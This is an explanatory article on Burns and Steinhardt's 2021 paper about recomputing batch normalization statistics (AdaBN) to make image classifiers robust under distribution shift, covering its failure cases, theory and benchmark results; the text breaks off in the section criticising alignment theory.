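# "Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness" by Collin Burns and Jacob Steinhardt (2021)

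## Recomputing batch normalization statistics, 2016 to 2020

*Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* is a 2021 conference paper by Collin Burns and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley. It examines a method for improving a trained image classifier's performance on images unlike those it was trained on. The method recomputes the means and variances in the classifier's batch normalization layers on the new images, without labels or retraining. Burns and Steinhardt found that this helps much with only a narrow set of changes, mostly in texture and style, and that it makes the classifier worse on some others.

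### Kinds of shift

Machine learning usually relies on the assumption that a model will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on. Distribution shift occurs when this assumption fails. For example, a phone app might be trained to identify plants from summer photographs and then used in November. Researchers call the training distribution the source and the distribution in use the target.

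Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. In symbols, p_s(x) ≠ p_t(x) while p_s(y|x) = p_t(y|x), where x is the image, y is its label, and s and t stand for source and target. For example, fog changes nearly every pixel a car's camera records, but it doesn't change the label of a stop sign. Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs. For example, a hospital takes more chest X-rays of pneumonia in January than in July, even if pneumonia looks the same in both months.

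Unsupervised domain adaptation covers any method that uses unlabeled target data to improve accuracy on the target. For example, a factory whose inspection camera has gathered dust may have thousands of dusty photographs of its parts. Even if nobody has marked which parts are defective, the photographs contain information about how dust changes a picture. A common way to use such data is feature alignment, which changes a model or its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) so that source and target data produce similar activation distributions. Some alignment methods require a new round of training. The method here is post-hoc, meaning that it works on an already trained model and leaves the weights unchanged.

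### Batch normalization

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel, with one activation per position and high values where the filter's pattern occurs. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) proposed speeding up training by rescaling every channel. With batch normalization and a few other changes, an image classifier reached its original accuracy in one fourteenth of the training steps.

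For a single channel, the procedure during training goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of N images and collect the channel's activations from all of them, at all positions. If the grid measures H by W, this gives N × H × W numbers.
2. Compute one mean μ and one variance σ² from the whole pool.
3. Subtract μ from each activation and divide by the standard deviation, so that the channel has mean 0 and variance 1.
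4. Multiply by γ and add β, two numbers that the network learns for each channel. They allow it to restore the original scale where that works better.

As formulas, with sums over all images in the batch and all positions in the image:

μ = (1 / NHW) · Σ x

σ² = (1 / NHW) · Σ (x − μ)²

y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. With 32 images and a grid of 56 by 56, a single mean and variance summarize 100,352 activations. Ioffe and Szegedy pooled over positions because a convolutional filter processes every part of the image the same way, and they wanted the normalization to do the same. The drawback is that the layer must use the same mean and variance for every image in the batch and every region of each image.

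During training, the output for one picture therefore depends on the other pictures in its batch. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted a trained network to always give the same output for the same input, so after training they replaced the batch values with fixed estimates of the mean and variance over the training data. This became standard practice. The layer then applies the same linear function to every activation in the channel.

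Frozen training statistics can distort activations when the target data differ from the source data. Suppose a channel that detects edges had mean 4 and standard deviation 2 in training. An edge with activation 6 is then normalized to (6 − 4) / 2 = 1, before scaling by γ and shifting by β. In fog the contrast drops, the channel's mean falls to 1 and its standard deviation to 0.5, and the same edge produces an activation of only 1.5. The frozen statistics normalize this to (1.5 − 4) / 2 = −1.25, which in training would have indicated a clear absence of an edge. Statistics computed from foggy images give (1.5 − 1) / 0.5 = 1, the same value as in training.

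Ioffe and Szegedy wrote in their conclusion that they planned to check whether recomputing only the means and variances would let a network generalize to new data distributions.

### AdaBN

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) proposed Adaptive Batch Normalization, or AdaBN, in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Practical Domain Adaptation*. They pass all the unlabeled target images through the trained network, compute each channel's mean and standard deviation on them, and classify the target images with these values in place of the source values. The weights, γ and β stay the same, and nothing needs tuning. Each corrected layer feeds the next, so the corrections build on each other. Li and colleagues argued that a deep stack of these simple shifts and rescalings can amount to a highly non-linear transformation.

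They reasoned that a network's weights store knowledge of the task, meaning which features go with which label, while its batch normalization statistics store knowledge of the domain. They supported this with a pilot experiment on images of the same classes from two collections, the Caltech-256 dataset and Bing search results. They ran the images in batches of 64 through a network trained on ImageNet and, for each batch, concatenated the means and variances of one layer into a vector. A linear classifier could tell almost perfectly from this vector which collection a batch came from, and the vectors from the two collections formed separate clusters in both shallow and deep layers.

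This is good evidence that the statistics carry information about the domain, but weaker evidence for the other half of the hypothesis, that they carry little about the task. Both collections covered the same classes, so the experiment could not show whether the statistics also change with the mix of classes.

Office is a standard test with images of 31 classes of objects from Amazon, a digital camera and a webcam. Across its six source-target pairs, AdaBN raised average accuracy from 75.5% to 76.7%, the best result of any single method that Li and colleagues compared. The gain from Amazon to webcam was almost four points, but accuracy fell in three pairs, by half a point at most.

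### The benchmarks

Most later work on the method uses ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The corruptions are types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage such as heavy JPEG compression. Each is applied at five severities, so ImageNet-C contains 75 altered copies of every image. CIFAR-10-C and TinyImageNet-C were made the same way from two datasets of smaller images.

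The usual score on ImageNet-C is mean corruption error. For each kind of corruption, the model's error rates at the five severities are summed and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older, much weaker network. These ratios are then averaged over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, so ResNet-50's 76.7% means that it makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it gets 76.7% of the images wrong. The scaling keeps hard corruptions from dominating the average. AlexNet misclassifies about 89% of images with Gaussian noise, for example, but only 56% of those with altered brightness.

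The other benchmarks depart from ImageNet in different ways. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2 to match ImageNet as closely as possible. They drew 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period, and had paid workers select them under the original instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points, which they attributed to slightly harder images. Stylized ImageNet, from Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, replaces the texture of each ImageNet picture with the style of a randomly chosen painting but keeps the shapes.

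*Natural Adversarial Examples*, by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, including Steinhardt (2019), introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs selected because ResNet-50 got them wrong. *The Many Faces of Robustness*, by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), introduced ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 artistic renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) photographed everyday objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, and measured a 40 to 45% drop in performance.

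### The two papers of 2020

Until 2020 hardly anyone had applied AdaBN to these robustness benchmarks. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, attributed this partly to the benchmarks' rules. In the standard ImageNet-C test, a model must classify each image without using the others. But a car's camera in a hailstorm records hail in frame after frame, and a medical scanner leaves the same marks on every scan. In such settings a model could use the unlabeled images it already has, so the standard test underestimates how well it would do.

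They therefore sorted the ImageNet-C images by corruption and severity and recomputed the statistics within each group. ResNet-50's mean corruption error fell from 76.7% to 62.2%, and its accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. All 25 pre-trained models they took from a public library improved, often by about ten points of corruption error. Models trained specifically for robustness improved too. The error of the best ResNet-50 among them fell from 53.6% to 45.4%, a record for that architecture.

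A handful of images gives a poor estimate of a mean and a poorer one of a variance, so for small batches Schneider and colleagues blended old and new statistics:

μ̄ = N / (N + n) · μ_s + n / (N + n) · μ_t

and likewise for the variance. Here n is the number of target images, and N (no longer the batch size) sets how many images' worth of trust the source statistics get. With N = 16, a single target image was enough to bring ResNet-50's score down to 71.4%. Without any blending it took about eight images to beat the frozen statistics, and most of the benefit had arrived by 32.

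Schneider and colleagues concluded that researchers should report adapted scores alongside the usual ones on every corruption benchmark and in other tests of generalization to new distributions. That is reasonable where images arrive in long, uniform runs. But the adapted scores depend heavily on how the benchmark images are sorted. Every image in a group has the same corruption at the same severity, which is close to ideal for a method that applies one correction to the whole group.

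Nado, Padhy and colleagues at Google arrived at nearly the same method from engineering practice in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020). Large services already group incoming requests into batches because their hardware runs faster that way, so each batch provides a sample of current data. They computed fresh statistics from each test batch. With this method, ResNet-50 reached a mean corruption error of 60.28%, to their knowledge the best result at the time for a model without extra data augmentation or changes to training. They also found that statistics from the first batch of a given corruption worked almost as well for later batches, so predictions need not depend on which images arrive together.

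They gave calibration as much weight as accuracy. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and under distribution shift, networks tend to make wrong predictions with high confidence. Recomputing the batch normalization statistics reduced this error on the corruption benchmarks, even when a batch mixed up to 19 kinds of corruption.

### Where the gains stopped

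Both papers were open about where the method failed. The results of Schneider and colleagues for ResNet-50 vary widely from one test set to the next:

| Test set | Error, source statistics | Error, recomputed statistics |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, sorted by corruption | 60.8% | 49.3% |
| ImageNet-C, corruptions mixed | 61.1% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 63.8% | 59.9% |
| ObjectNet | 78.2% | 76.0% |

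The second row comes from a control experiment in which Schneider and colleagues mixed the corruptions and severities together before recomputing the statistics. The benefit almost disappeared, even though the types of corruption were the same. Recomputing the statistics helped slightly on ObjectNet, but ResNet-50 versions trained without batch normalization did clearly better, with errors near 71%. On ImageNet-A, error was above 99% with or without recomputed statistics.

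On ImageNetV2 they saw no improvement, and Nado and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 62.02% to 58.32%, which they thought was to be expected. If new photographs resemble the old ones, the training statistics already describe them well, and estimates from one small batch can only be noisier. Calibration error still fell from 0.085 to 0.065, so a user who cared mainly about calibration might accept the lower accuracy.

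Pre-training on very large image collections also removed the benefit. When Schneider and colleagues recomputed the statistics of a ResNeXt-101 network trained only on ImageNet, its mean corruption error fell from 66.6% to 56.7%. The same network pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images barely changed, going from 51.7% to 51.6%, and a larger version got worse, going from 45.7% to 47.3%. Nado and colleagues also found that recomputing hurt a model trained with 300 million extra images. They suspected that such a large collection already contains many images resembling the corrupted ones, so its statistics would work better than those of a small test batch. Neither paper tested this explanation directly. If it is right, recomputing helps most for models with modest training data.

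In an appendix, Schneider and colleagues also advised shuffling the test images before batching them. Benchmark files often list images class by class, and the statistics of a single-class batch reflect the class as well as the shift. Burns and Steinhardt later made this problem one of their failure cases.

In the reviews that NeurIPS published with Schneider and colleagues' paper (2020), one referee objected that the method seemed to fix a problem specific to ImageNet-C, since the gains did not appear on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Schneider and colleagues replied with the ImageNet-R results. The referee still doubted that the shifts the method repairs are the most common ones in reality, but raised the score from 4 to 6, granting that it is hard to define which shifts occur in reality and that the other referees considered these shifts important.

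Schneider and colleagues offered a partial explanation. They wrote that adaptation helps only with systematic shifts, which many inputs share, and only if the features the model relies on are still present in the new images. They suspected that on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet the learned features were themselves the problem. The first condition fits the shuffled corruptions. It fits ImageNet-R less well, because error fell by almost four points there even though the collection mixes many kinds of artistic rendition. Without an account of what makes a shift systematic for the network, nobody could predict whether a new shift would behave like ImageNet-R or like the shuffled corruptions. Burns and Steinhardt then took up the method, observing that neither paper had shown why it works so well on ImageNet-C or why it helps so much less elsewhere.

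## Three ways the 2021 paper made alignment fail

Burns and Steinhardt found three kinds of shift on which recomputing the statistics makes a model less accurate than leaving it alone. Earlier research had shown that alignment works less well when the mix of classes changes, but the other two failures were new. One occurs when some parts of each image change differently from other parts, and the other when some images change differently from others. For each failure, they worked through a toy example with one or two numbers in place of an image, then produced a similar failure in a real network.

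### Setup

For ImageNet and its variants, Burns and Steinhardt used the pre-trained ResNet-50 from torchvision, a public library of vision models. For CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, they trained a 40-2 WideResNet, a 40-layer convolutional network with twice the usual number of channels. It has 37 batch normalization layers.

Burns and Steinhardt gave AdaBN all the unlabeled images in each target dataset, so noisy estimates from small batches can't explain the failures. On the corruption benchmarks, they applied it to each corruption and severity separately, then averaged the accuracies. This favorable sorting, the same as in 2020, again produced large gains, raising accuracy from 38.1% to 46.9% on ImageNet-C and from 72.3% to 83.6% on CIFAR-10-C.

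### Label shift

Suppose a classifier receives a single number x and chooses between two classes, −1 and +1. In the source data, both classes are equally common, and x follows a normal distribution with variance 1, centered at −2 for class −1 and at +2 for class +1. The best rule is to answer +1 whenever x is positive, which gets about 2.3% of each class wrong.

Now let class −1 grow from 1/2 to 7/8 of the data. Each class looks the same as before, so the old rule still has an error of 2.3%. But the overall mean has moved:

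μ_t = 7/8 · (−2) + 1/8 · 2 = −1.5

Alignment restores the source mean of 0 by adding 1.5 to every x. Class −1 now centers on −0.5, half a standard deviation from the boundary, and its error rises to 31%. Class +1 moves to 3.5, farther from the boundary, but it makes up only an eighth of the data, so the total error is 27%. Aligning the variance as well doesn't change the error, because rescaling x around zero doesn't change its sign.

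The correction even goes in the wrong direction. When class −1 becomes more common, a borderline example is more likely to belong to it, so the best boundary moves up to about +0.49. The correction adds 1.5 to every x, which has the same effect as moving the boundary down to −1.5.

A counting argument shows that this is a problem for alignment in general. Suppose a method makes the feature distributions of source and target identical. A classifier using those features must then predict each class equally often in both. If a class makes up 1/2 of the source and 7/8 of the target, no single share of predictions can fit both, and the two error rates must add up to at least 3/8. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a looser but more general bound for two classes:

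ε_s + ε_t ≥ ½ · (d_Y − d_Z)²

Here ε_s and ε_t are the error rates on source and target, d_Y is the distance between their class proportions, and d_Z is the distance between their feature distributions. Both are Jensen-Shannon distances, which run from 0 to 1. The bound applies when d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. Better alignment makes d_Z smaller, which raises the minimum error. AdaBN matches only a mean and a variance per channel, so d_Z stays above zero and the minimum error is lower than it would be under perfect alignment.

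Experiments had suggested the same thing. In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) used the same collection of handwritten digits as source and target, then removed one digit class at a time from the target. The remaining target images still resembled the source, so no adaptation was necessary. Yet networks trained to align the two did steadily worse as more classes disappeared. When Johansson and colleagues refitted only the final classifier, using target labels, the networks did almost as well as one trained fully on the target. So the features still contained information about the digits, but alignment had moved the classes to where the original classifier mislabeled them.

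These experiments used networks trained with an alignment objective. Burns and Steinhardt showed that the post-hoc method has the same weakness and located it within the network. They computed AdaBN's statistics on the first k classes of CIFAR-10-C and tested the model on those classes, while still letting it predict any of the ten. Accuracy fell as k decreased, from 83.6% with all ten classes to below 50% with one.

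They then repeated the test with some normalization layers still using their source statistics. Leaving the last 16 of the 37 layers unchanged kept accuracy high even with a single class, but leaving the first layers unchanged did not help.

The likely reason is that early layers detect edges and colors, which occur in pictures of every class, while deep layers detect patterns specific to a few classes. Suppose a deep channel has an activation of about 5 for frogs and 0 for everything else, and one training image in ten shows a frog. The channel's mean is then 0.5 and its standard deviation about 1.5, so the normalized value for a frog is (5 − 0.5) / 1.5 = 3, which is strong evidence of a frog. If every target image shows a frog, the recomputed mean is 5, so the normalized value for a typical frog drops to 0, which was the average across all images in training, and the network loses this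 evidence for the correct class.

The class-subset results also show that the statistics of deep layers depend heavily on which classes are present. The pilot experiment of Li and colleagues could not test this because its two image collections covered the same classes. Because of this dependence, several later methods do not align the deep layers.

The results on TinyImageNet and its corrupted version, TinyImageNet-C, were similar but milder. Burns and Steinhardt found losses of roughly ten points on the smallest subsets, and on TinyImageNet-C it mattered less whether early or late layers were left unaligned. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so even a small fraction of them is fairly varied, which probably keeps the statistics in the deep layers closer to their usual values.

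A target with only one class is extreme, but changes in class proportions are common. Redko, Flamary and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Transport for Multi-source Domain Adaptation under Target Shift*, pointed to anomaly detection and to satellite images, where a model trained on one area has to classify a much wider one. The extreme case is more realistic for systems that recompute statistics from each small batch, because a batch may contain only one class, as when a wildlife camera photographs the same herd of deer for an hour.

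### Shifted positions

Batch normalization pools its statistics over all positions in a channel, so a change in one part of the image alters the correction that AdaBN applies to every other part.

In Burns and Steinhardt's toy example, two numbers represent two positions in an image. The first, x₁, has mean 2 for class −1 and mean 6 for class +1. The second, x₂, has mean 4 for both classes, so it contains no information about the label. Both have variance 1 within each class. The classifier predicts +1 when x₁ is above 4, and its error is again about 2.3%.

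Now set x₂ to 0 in every example. The classifier doesn't use x₂, so its answers stay the same. But the mean over both positions falls from 4 to 2, and AdaBN corrects for this by changing x₁ as well:

x̃₁ = s · (x₁ − 2) + 4, where s = σ_s / σ_t

The center of class −1 moves from x₁ = 2 to x₁ = 4, which is on the decision boundary, so the classifier gets half of the class wrong.

The paper gives the two variances as σ_s² = 1 and σ_t² = 1/2, which makes s about 1.41. These values include only the spread within one class at one position. Batch normalization would also include the distance between the two classes and, after the shift, the distance between the two positions. The pooled variances are then 3 and 6.5, and s is about 0.68, so AdaBN would shrink the values instead of stretching them. This correction doesn't change the conclusion, because s multiplies x₁ − 2, which is zero at the center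 of class −1. That center lands on the boundary for any s, so the error on class −1 is still 50%, and the total error is still 25%.

In the image test, Burns and Steinhardt covered the edges of every picture with a black border a quarter of the image wide on each side, leaving only the central 25% of the area visible.

| Test set with black border | Source statistics | AdaBN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.0% | 52.5% |
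| TinyImageNet | 22.6% | 11.8% |

The border itself causes most of the accuracy loss on both datasets, since the same models score 94.8% on intact CIFAR-10 images and 63.8% on intact TinyImageNet images. AdaBN then lowers accuracy by another 12.5 points on CIFAR-10 and by almost half of what remains on TinyImageNet.

To check the cause, Burns and Steinhardt plotted channels after the first and twenty-first normalization layers. The border had lower activations than a normal image after the first layer and higher ones after the twenty-first. In both cases, AdaBN pulled the channel's mean back toward its usual value, which distorted the activations at the center, where the object was. Those activations were closer to normal without AdaBN.

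Alignment fails here even though the images meet the two conditions that Schneider and colleagues set in 2020, a systematic shift and surviving features. Every image has exactly the same border, and enough of the object remains for the unadapted CIFAR-10 model to get 65% right. A shift that is systematic across images can still make alignment fail if it is uneven within each image.

A border that hides three quarters of the picture is artificial, and anyone who noticed it could crop it off, but milder versions are easy to find. Films often have black bars, endoscopes produce a round image on a dark background, and mud may cover the lower half of a car's camera lens. Burns and Steinhardt report only one border width, so they don't show how much of an image has to change before AdaBN does harm.

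### Shifted examples

The third failure can occur just because one kind of image within a class becomes more common, even if the classes keep their proportions and the individual images contain nothing new.

Suppose class −1 consists of two equally common groups, one centered on −9 and the other on −1, each with variance 1. The classifier labels any negative number −1. To keep the example simple, Burns and Steinhardt normalize this class by itself. Its mean is −5 and its variance is 17, of which 16 comes from the distance between the groups.

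Now let the group at −9 grow to 3/4 of the class. This makes the task easier, because that group is far from the boundary, and the error on the class falls from 7.9% to 4.0%. The mean becomes −7 and the variance 13, and full alignment transforms each value as follows:

x̃ = √(17/13) · (x + 7) − 5

The group at −9 moves to about −7.3, which is harmless. The group at −1 moves across the boundary to about +1.9, and the classifier now misclassifies 95% of it. The error on the whole class rises to 24%, even though the shift had made the data easier to classify.

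In the real example, AdaBN lowered accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set from 94.8% to 92.8%, even though nobody had altered those images. Burns and Steinhardt traced the drop to data augmentation, the common practice of randomly altering training images so that a network sees more variety. For CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, they had padded each training image with a black margin and cut out a random piece of the original size, so many training images had a black strip along an edge that the test images lacked.

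The stored statistics thus describe a mixture of visibly cropped and nearly intact images, while the test set contains only intact ones. In one channel of the first normalization layer, the cropped version of an image produced a spike of activations around 0.5 that was absent for the uncropped version. Without the spike, the channel's mean was lower, so AdaBN raised all the other activations, even though they needed no correction.

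The remedy is to apply the training augmentation to the target images while computing the statistics, and then to classify the images without it. The full results, in percent accuracy, are mixed:

| Test set | Source statistics | AdaBN | AdaBN with augmentation | Effect of augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 92.8 | 94.8 | +2.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 63.8 | 60.3 | 64.0 | +3.7 |
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 75.6 | 76.0 | +0.4 |
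| CIFAR-10-C | 72.3 | 83.6 | 86.7 | +3.1 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 24.7 | 40.1 | 41.8 | +1.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 38.1 | 46.9 | 43.3 | −3.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.2 | 60.9 | 63.8 | +2.9 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.1 | 10.2 | 8.4 | −1.8 |

On the three unaltered test sets, the augmentation recovers nearly all the accuracy AdaBN had lost. This is strong evidence for the diagnosis, at least for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, where the losses were large enough to matter.

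Nado and colleagues had seen a similar loss on ImageNetV2, and a slight one on ImageNet itself, and had thought it natural. But with augmentation, AdaBN reaches 63.8% on ImageNetV2, a little above the unadapted model's 63.2%. Most of the loss that Burns and Steinhardt measured there therefore came from the augmentation mismatch and not from the new photographs. The mismatch probably doesn't explain the whole loss, though. The same network with the same mismatch lost only 0.5 points on ImageNet, against 2.3 on ImageNetV2, and Schneider and colleagues had found that with large batches, accuracy on both sets approached that of the unadapted model.

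The shuffled corruptions of Schneider and colleagues were a partial precedent for this third failure. Adaptation stopped helping there but did not make performance worse, so differences between examples are not always harmful. The 2021 paper showed that these differences can make AdaBN harm a model that was already performing well.

This is the most natural of the three shifts because it requires nothing unusual in the target data. Most image classifiers are trained on augmented images and then used on unaltered ones. The harm is also the smallest, at most 3.5 points on unaltered images, and anyone who knows how the model was trained can avoid it.

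However, this remedy made results worse on ImageNet-C and Stylized ImageNet. A likely cause is that the usual ImageNet augmentation crops a piece of random size and enlarges it to fill the frame. Enlarging a noisy picture smooths the noise, and enlarging a painted one widens the brush strokes, so the statistics reflect a somewhat different texture from the one in the test images. The CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet crops don't change the scale, and the augmentation helped on the corrupted versions of those datasets. Whether to use the augmentation on an ImageNet model therefore depends on the kind of shift, which someone adapting a model to unfamiliar images may not know.

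## The 2021 paper's explanation of when alignment helps

AdaBN applies one correction to a whole channel, and Burns and Steinhardt used this fact to explain both its failures and its successes. Suppose a shift multiplies every activation in a channel by the same number a and adds the same number b, in every image and at every position:

x′ = a·x + b, with a > 0

If the channel had mean μ and standard deviation σ in training, it now has mean aμ + b and standard deviation aσ. Normalizing with these new values gives

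(x′ − aμ − b) / (aσ) = (ax − aμ) / (aσ) = (x − μ) / σ

which is what the layer computed before the shift. Every later layer then receives its usual input, so the network's answers don't change at all. A green tint that adds the same amount to the green value of every pixel would fit this condition. A filter in the first layer computes a weighted sum of pixel values, so the tint raises all of its activations by the same amount, except where the filter overlaps the edge of the picture.

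A black border breaks the condition because no single a and b describe both the border, where every pixel becomes zero, and the center, where nothing changes. Burns and Steinhardt treat the other two failures as violations of the same assumption, that all images and positions shift in similar ways. But in the toy examples for label shift and shifted examples, no individual activation changes, so a = 1 and b = 0 satisfy the condition exactly. The mean moves only because the mix of images has changed. AdaBN therefore also requires the target to contain the same mix of images as the source, apart from the shift itself. A user with only unlabeled images may not be able to check this easily.

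### Shifts that nearly fit

An appendix to the paper covers shifts that fit only approximately. In this theorem, a single number x becomes x′ = ax + b + e, where the error e averages zero and never exceeds r in size. If e is uncorrelated with x, the realigned value differs from the original x by at most

2·|x − μ|·δ + (r/a)·(1 + 2δ), where δ = r/(aσ) and δ < 1

The bound depends on how large the error is relative to the rescaling. AdaBN undoes the shift by dividing by a, which also divides the error by a. In the earlier example, fog reduced a channel's standard deviation from 2 to 0.5, so a is 1/4 and the correction quadruples any error. With r = 0.05, the theorem guarantees that AdaBN recovers an edge activation of 6 to within 0.64. With r = 0.25, the guarantee is only to within 4, or two standard deviations, which is too loose to be useful.

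If the error is correlated with x, δ is larger and the guarantee is weaker. The printed proof applies the inequality 1/(1 − z) ≤ 1 + 2z for all z between 0 and 1, but the inequality holds only up to z = 1/2. The uncorrelated case doesn't need this step, because an uncorrelated error can only increase the variance. The theorem covers only one number at one layer, so it doesn't show how errors accumulate through a deep network.

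### Why real shifts might fit

Burns and Steinhardt give an intuitive argument that many real shifts come close to this form. Each filter detects some pattern, and a shift may make that pattern more or less common everywhere. Suppose green is evidence of a frog, and then every image becomes greener. A somewhat green image should no longer count as evidence of a frog, but a very green one still should. Aligning the mean makes this adjustment, but it does harm if the channel's mean has risen because the target contains more frogs, as in the label shift failure.

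Aligning the variance helps when a pattern becomes fainter. If edges blur, a filter that detects sharp edges produces activations closer to zero, but the next layer still needs inputs in the range it was trained on. Dividing by the new, smaller standard deviation amplifies the remaining signal.

### Texture and style

The paper argues that AdaBN mainly repairs changes in texture and style. Part of the argument rests on the cue-conflict experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, which used pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, ResNet-50's matched the texture 77.9% of the time, while people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time. Burns and Steinhardt inferred that most hidden layers capture texture and style more than shape. If so, adjusting the activations can fix mostly changes in texture and style,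 and a more abstract change might not even show up in the activations.

There is evidence against this inference from a network's answers to the contents of its hidden layers. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) froze a trained ResNet-50 and fitted simple linear classifiers to the output of its last convolutional layer. On cue-conflict pictures from 16 classes, these classifiers identified the texture 80.9% of the time and the shape 66.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. So the hidden layers contain plenty of information about shape, even though the network's final answers mostly follow texture.

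Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) also question the texture bias itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They removed one kind of information from pictures at a time instead of setting two against each other. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the pictures into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. They used pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, so the drops might differ on harder ones. Still, the result makes it hard to maintain that the network uses little besides texture.

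The link to style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another, is better support. Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), largely the same team that had proposed AdaBN, showed in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* that the standard technique amounts to aligning feature distributions between two images. They then tried a simpler version, adjusting random noise until its activations resembled those of a content image and the mean and standard deviation of each channel matched those of a style image. This also produced convincing style transfer. Burns and Steinhardt therefore suggest that AdaBN in effect transfers the style of the source back onto the target.

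The mathematics supports this without any assumption about texture bias. A mean and a variance pooled over all positions don't depend on how the activations are arranged, so they contain no direct information about layout. AdaBN can correct for a change in the strength of a picture's edges but not for a chair lying on its side.

### The benchmark results

If this explanation is right, AdaBN should help when texture and style change but make little difference when the images' content changes. The table shows calibration error alongside the accuracies already given for the five shifted benchmarks, all in percent.

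| Test set | Accuracy, source statistics | Accuracy, AdaBN | Calibration error, source statistics | Calibration error, AdaBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 72.3 | 83.6 | 21.5 | 11.3 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 24.7 | 40.1 | 25.0 | 15.2 |
| ImageNet-C | 38.1 | 46.9 | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.1 | 10.2 | 30.9 | 12.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.2 | 60.9 | 10.6 | 10.3 |

Alignment raises accuracy on the corrupted and stylized images and lowers it on ImageNetV2, whose photographs should have much the same textures as ImageNet's. Burns and Steinhardt also cite Schneider and colleagues, who found little or no gain on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

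Burns and Steinhardt report a relative gain of 43% on Stylized ImageNet, against 23% on ImageNet-C. The 43% is a gain of only 3.1 points from a very low start, and the adapted model still gets almost 90% of the images wrong. The images contain much more usable information than the adapted model uses. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on stylized images, the correct class was among its top five answers 79.0% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the same network trained on ordinary ImageNet.

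The way Stylized ImageNet was made probably explains the small gain. Its makers used adaptive instance normalization, which replaces the channel means and standard deviations of a content image with those of a style image, as *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (2021) describes. This is close to the kind of change that AdaBN reverses. But each image took its style from one of 79,434 paintings, chosen at random, so each has its own a and b, and a single correction for the whole dataset can undo only what the styles have in common. The mixed corruptions of Schneider and colleagues had the same problem. AdaBN can help much only when the change in style is similar from image to image.

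The three ImageNet variants differ in more than style, so comparing them can't isolate the cause of the pattern. ImageNetV2 lowers the unadapted model's accuracy by only 13 points, compared with 38 for ImageNet-C and 69 for Stylized ImageNet, so there is less accuracy to recover. Much of the accuracy AdaBN lost on ImageNetV2 was also due to the augmentation mismatch. The paper doesn't include a cleaner test that changes style and content separately, matches the initial loss of accuracy, and then compares how much AdaBN recovers.

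### Calibration and other kinds of normalization

AdaBN improved calibration more consistently than accuracy. It reduced calibration error on all five benchmarks, by more than half on ImageNet-C and Stylized ImageNet but hardly at all on ImageNetV2. On Stylized ImageNet, the adapted model is still nearly useless as a classifier, but its confidence is less misleading, which helps if a person reviews the uncertain cases. Using the training augmentation made calibration slightly worse on every benchmark, even where it improved accuracy.

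Burns and Steinhardt also asked whether a network could get similar benefits from a single image rather than a batch. They trained the same WideResNet with two other kinds of normalization. Instance normalization computes a mean and variance for each channel of each image, and group normalization does the same for groups of channels.

On CIFAR-10-C, the best version with group normalization reached 81.7% accuracy and the best with instance normalization 81.5%, compared with 72.3% for ordinary batch normalization and 83.6% for AdaBN. These alternatives use no other test images, so they don't depend on which other images are in the target, yet the best of them achieved over four fifths of AdaBN's improvement. But on TinyImageNet-C, AdaBN reached 40.1% and none of the alternatives passed 23.2%. Part of that gap isn't due to the shift, since the alternatives were already worse on intact TinyImageNet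 images, with 59.3% at best against 63.8%. Burns and Steinhardt cautiously concluded that information from the batch can be important.

### The criticism of theory

Papers on feature alignment often justify it by saying that matching features make a model insensitive to the domain. Burns and Steinhardt object that matching the overall distributions p_s(x) and p_t(x) does not necessarily match the distributions within each class, p_s(x|y) and p_t(x|y). Zhao and colleagues had given an example in which the source data are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with class 1 in the upper half. The target data are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with class 1 in the lower half. A classifier that predicts class 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is always correct on both.

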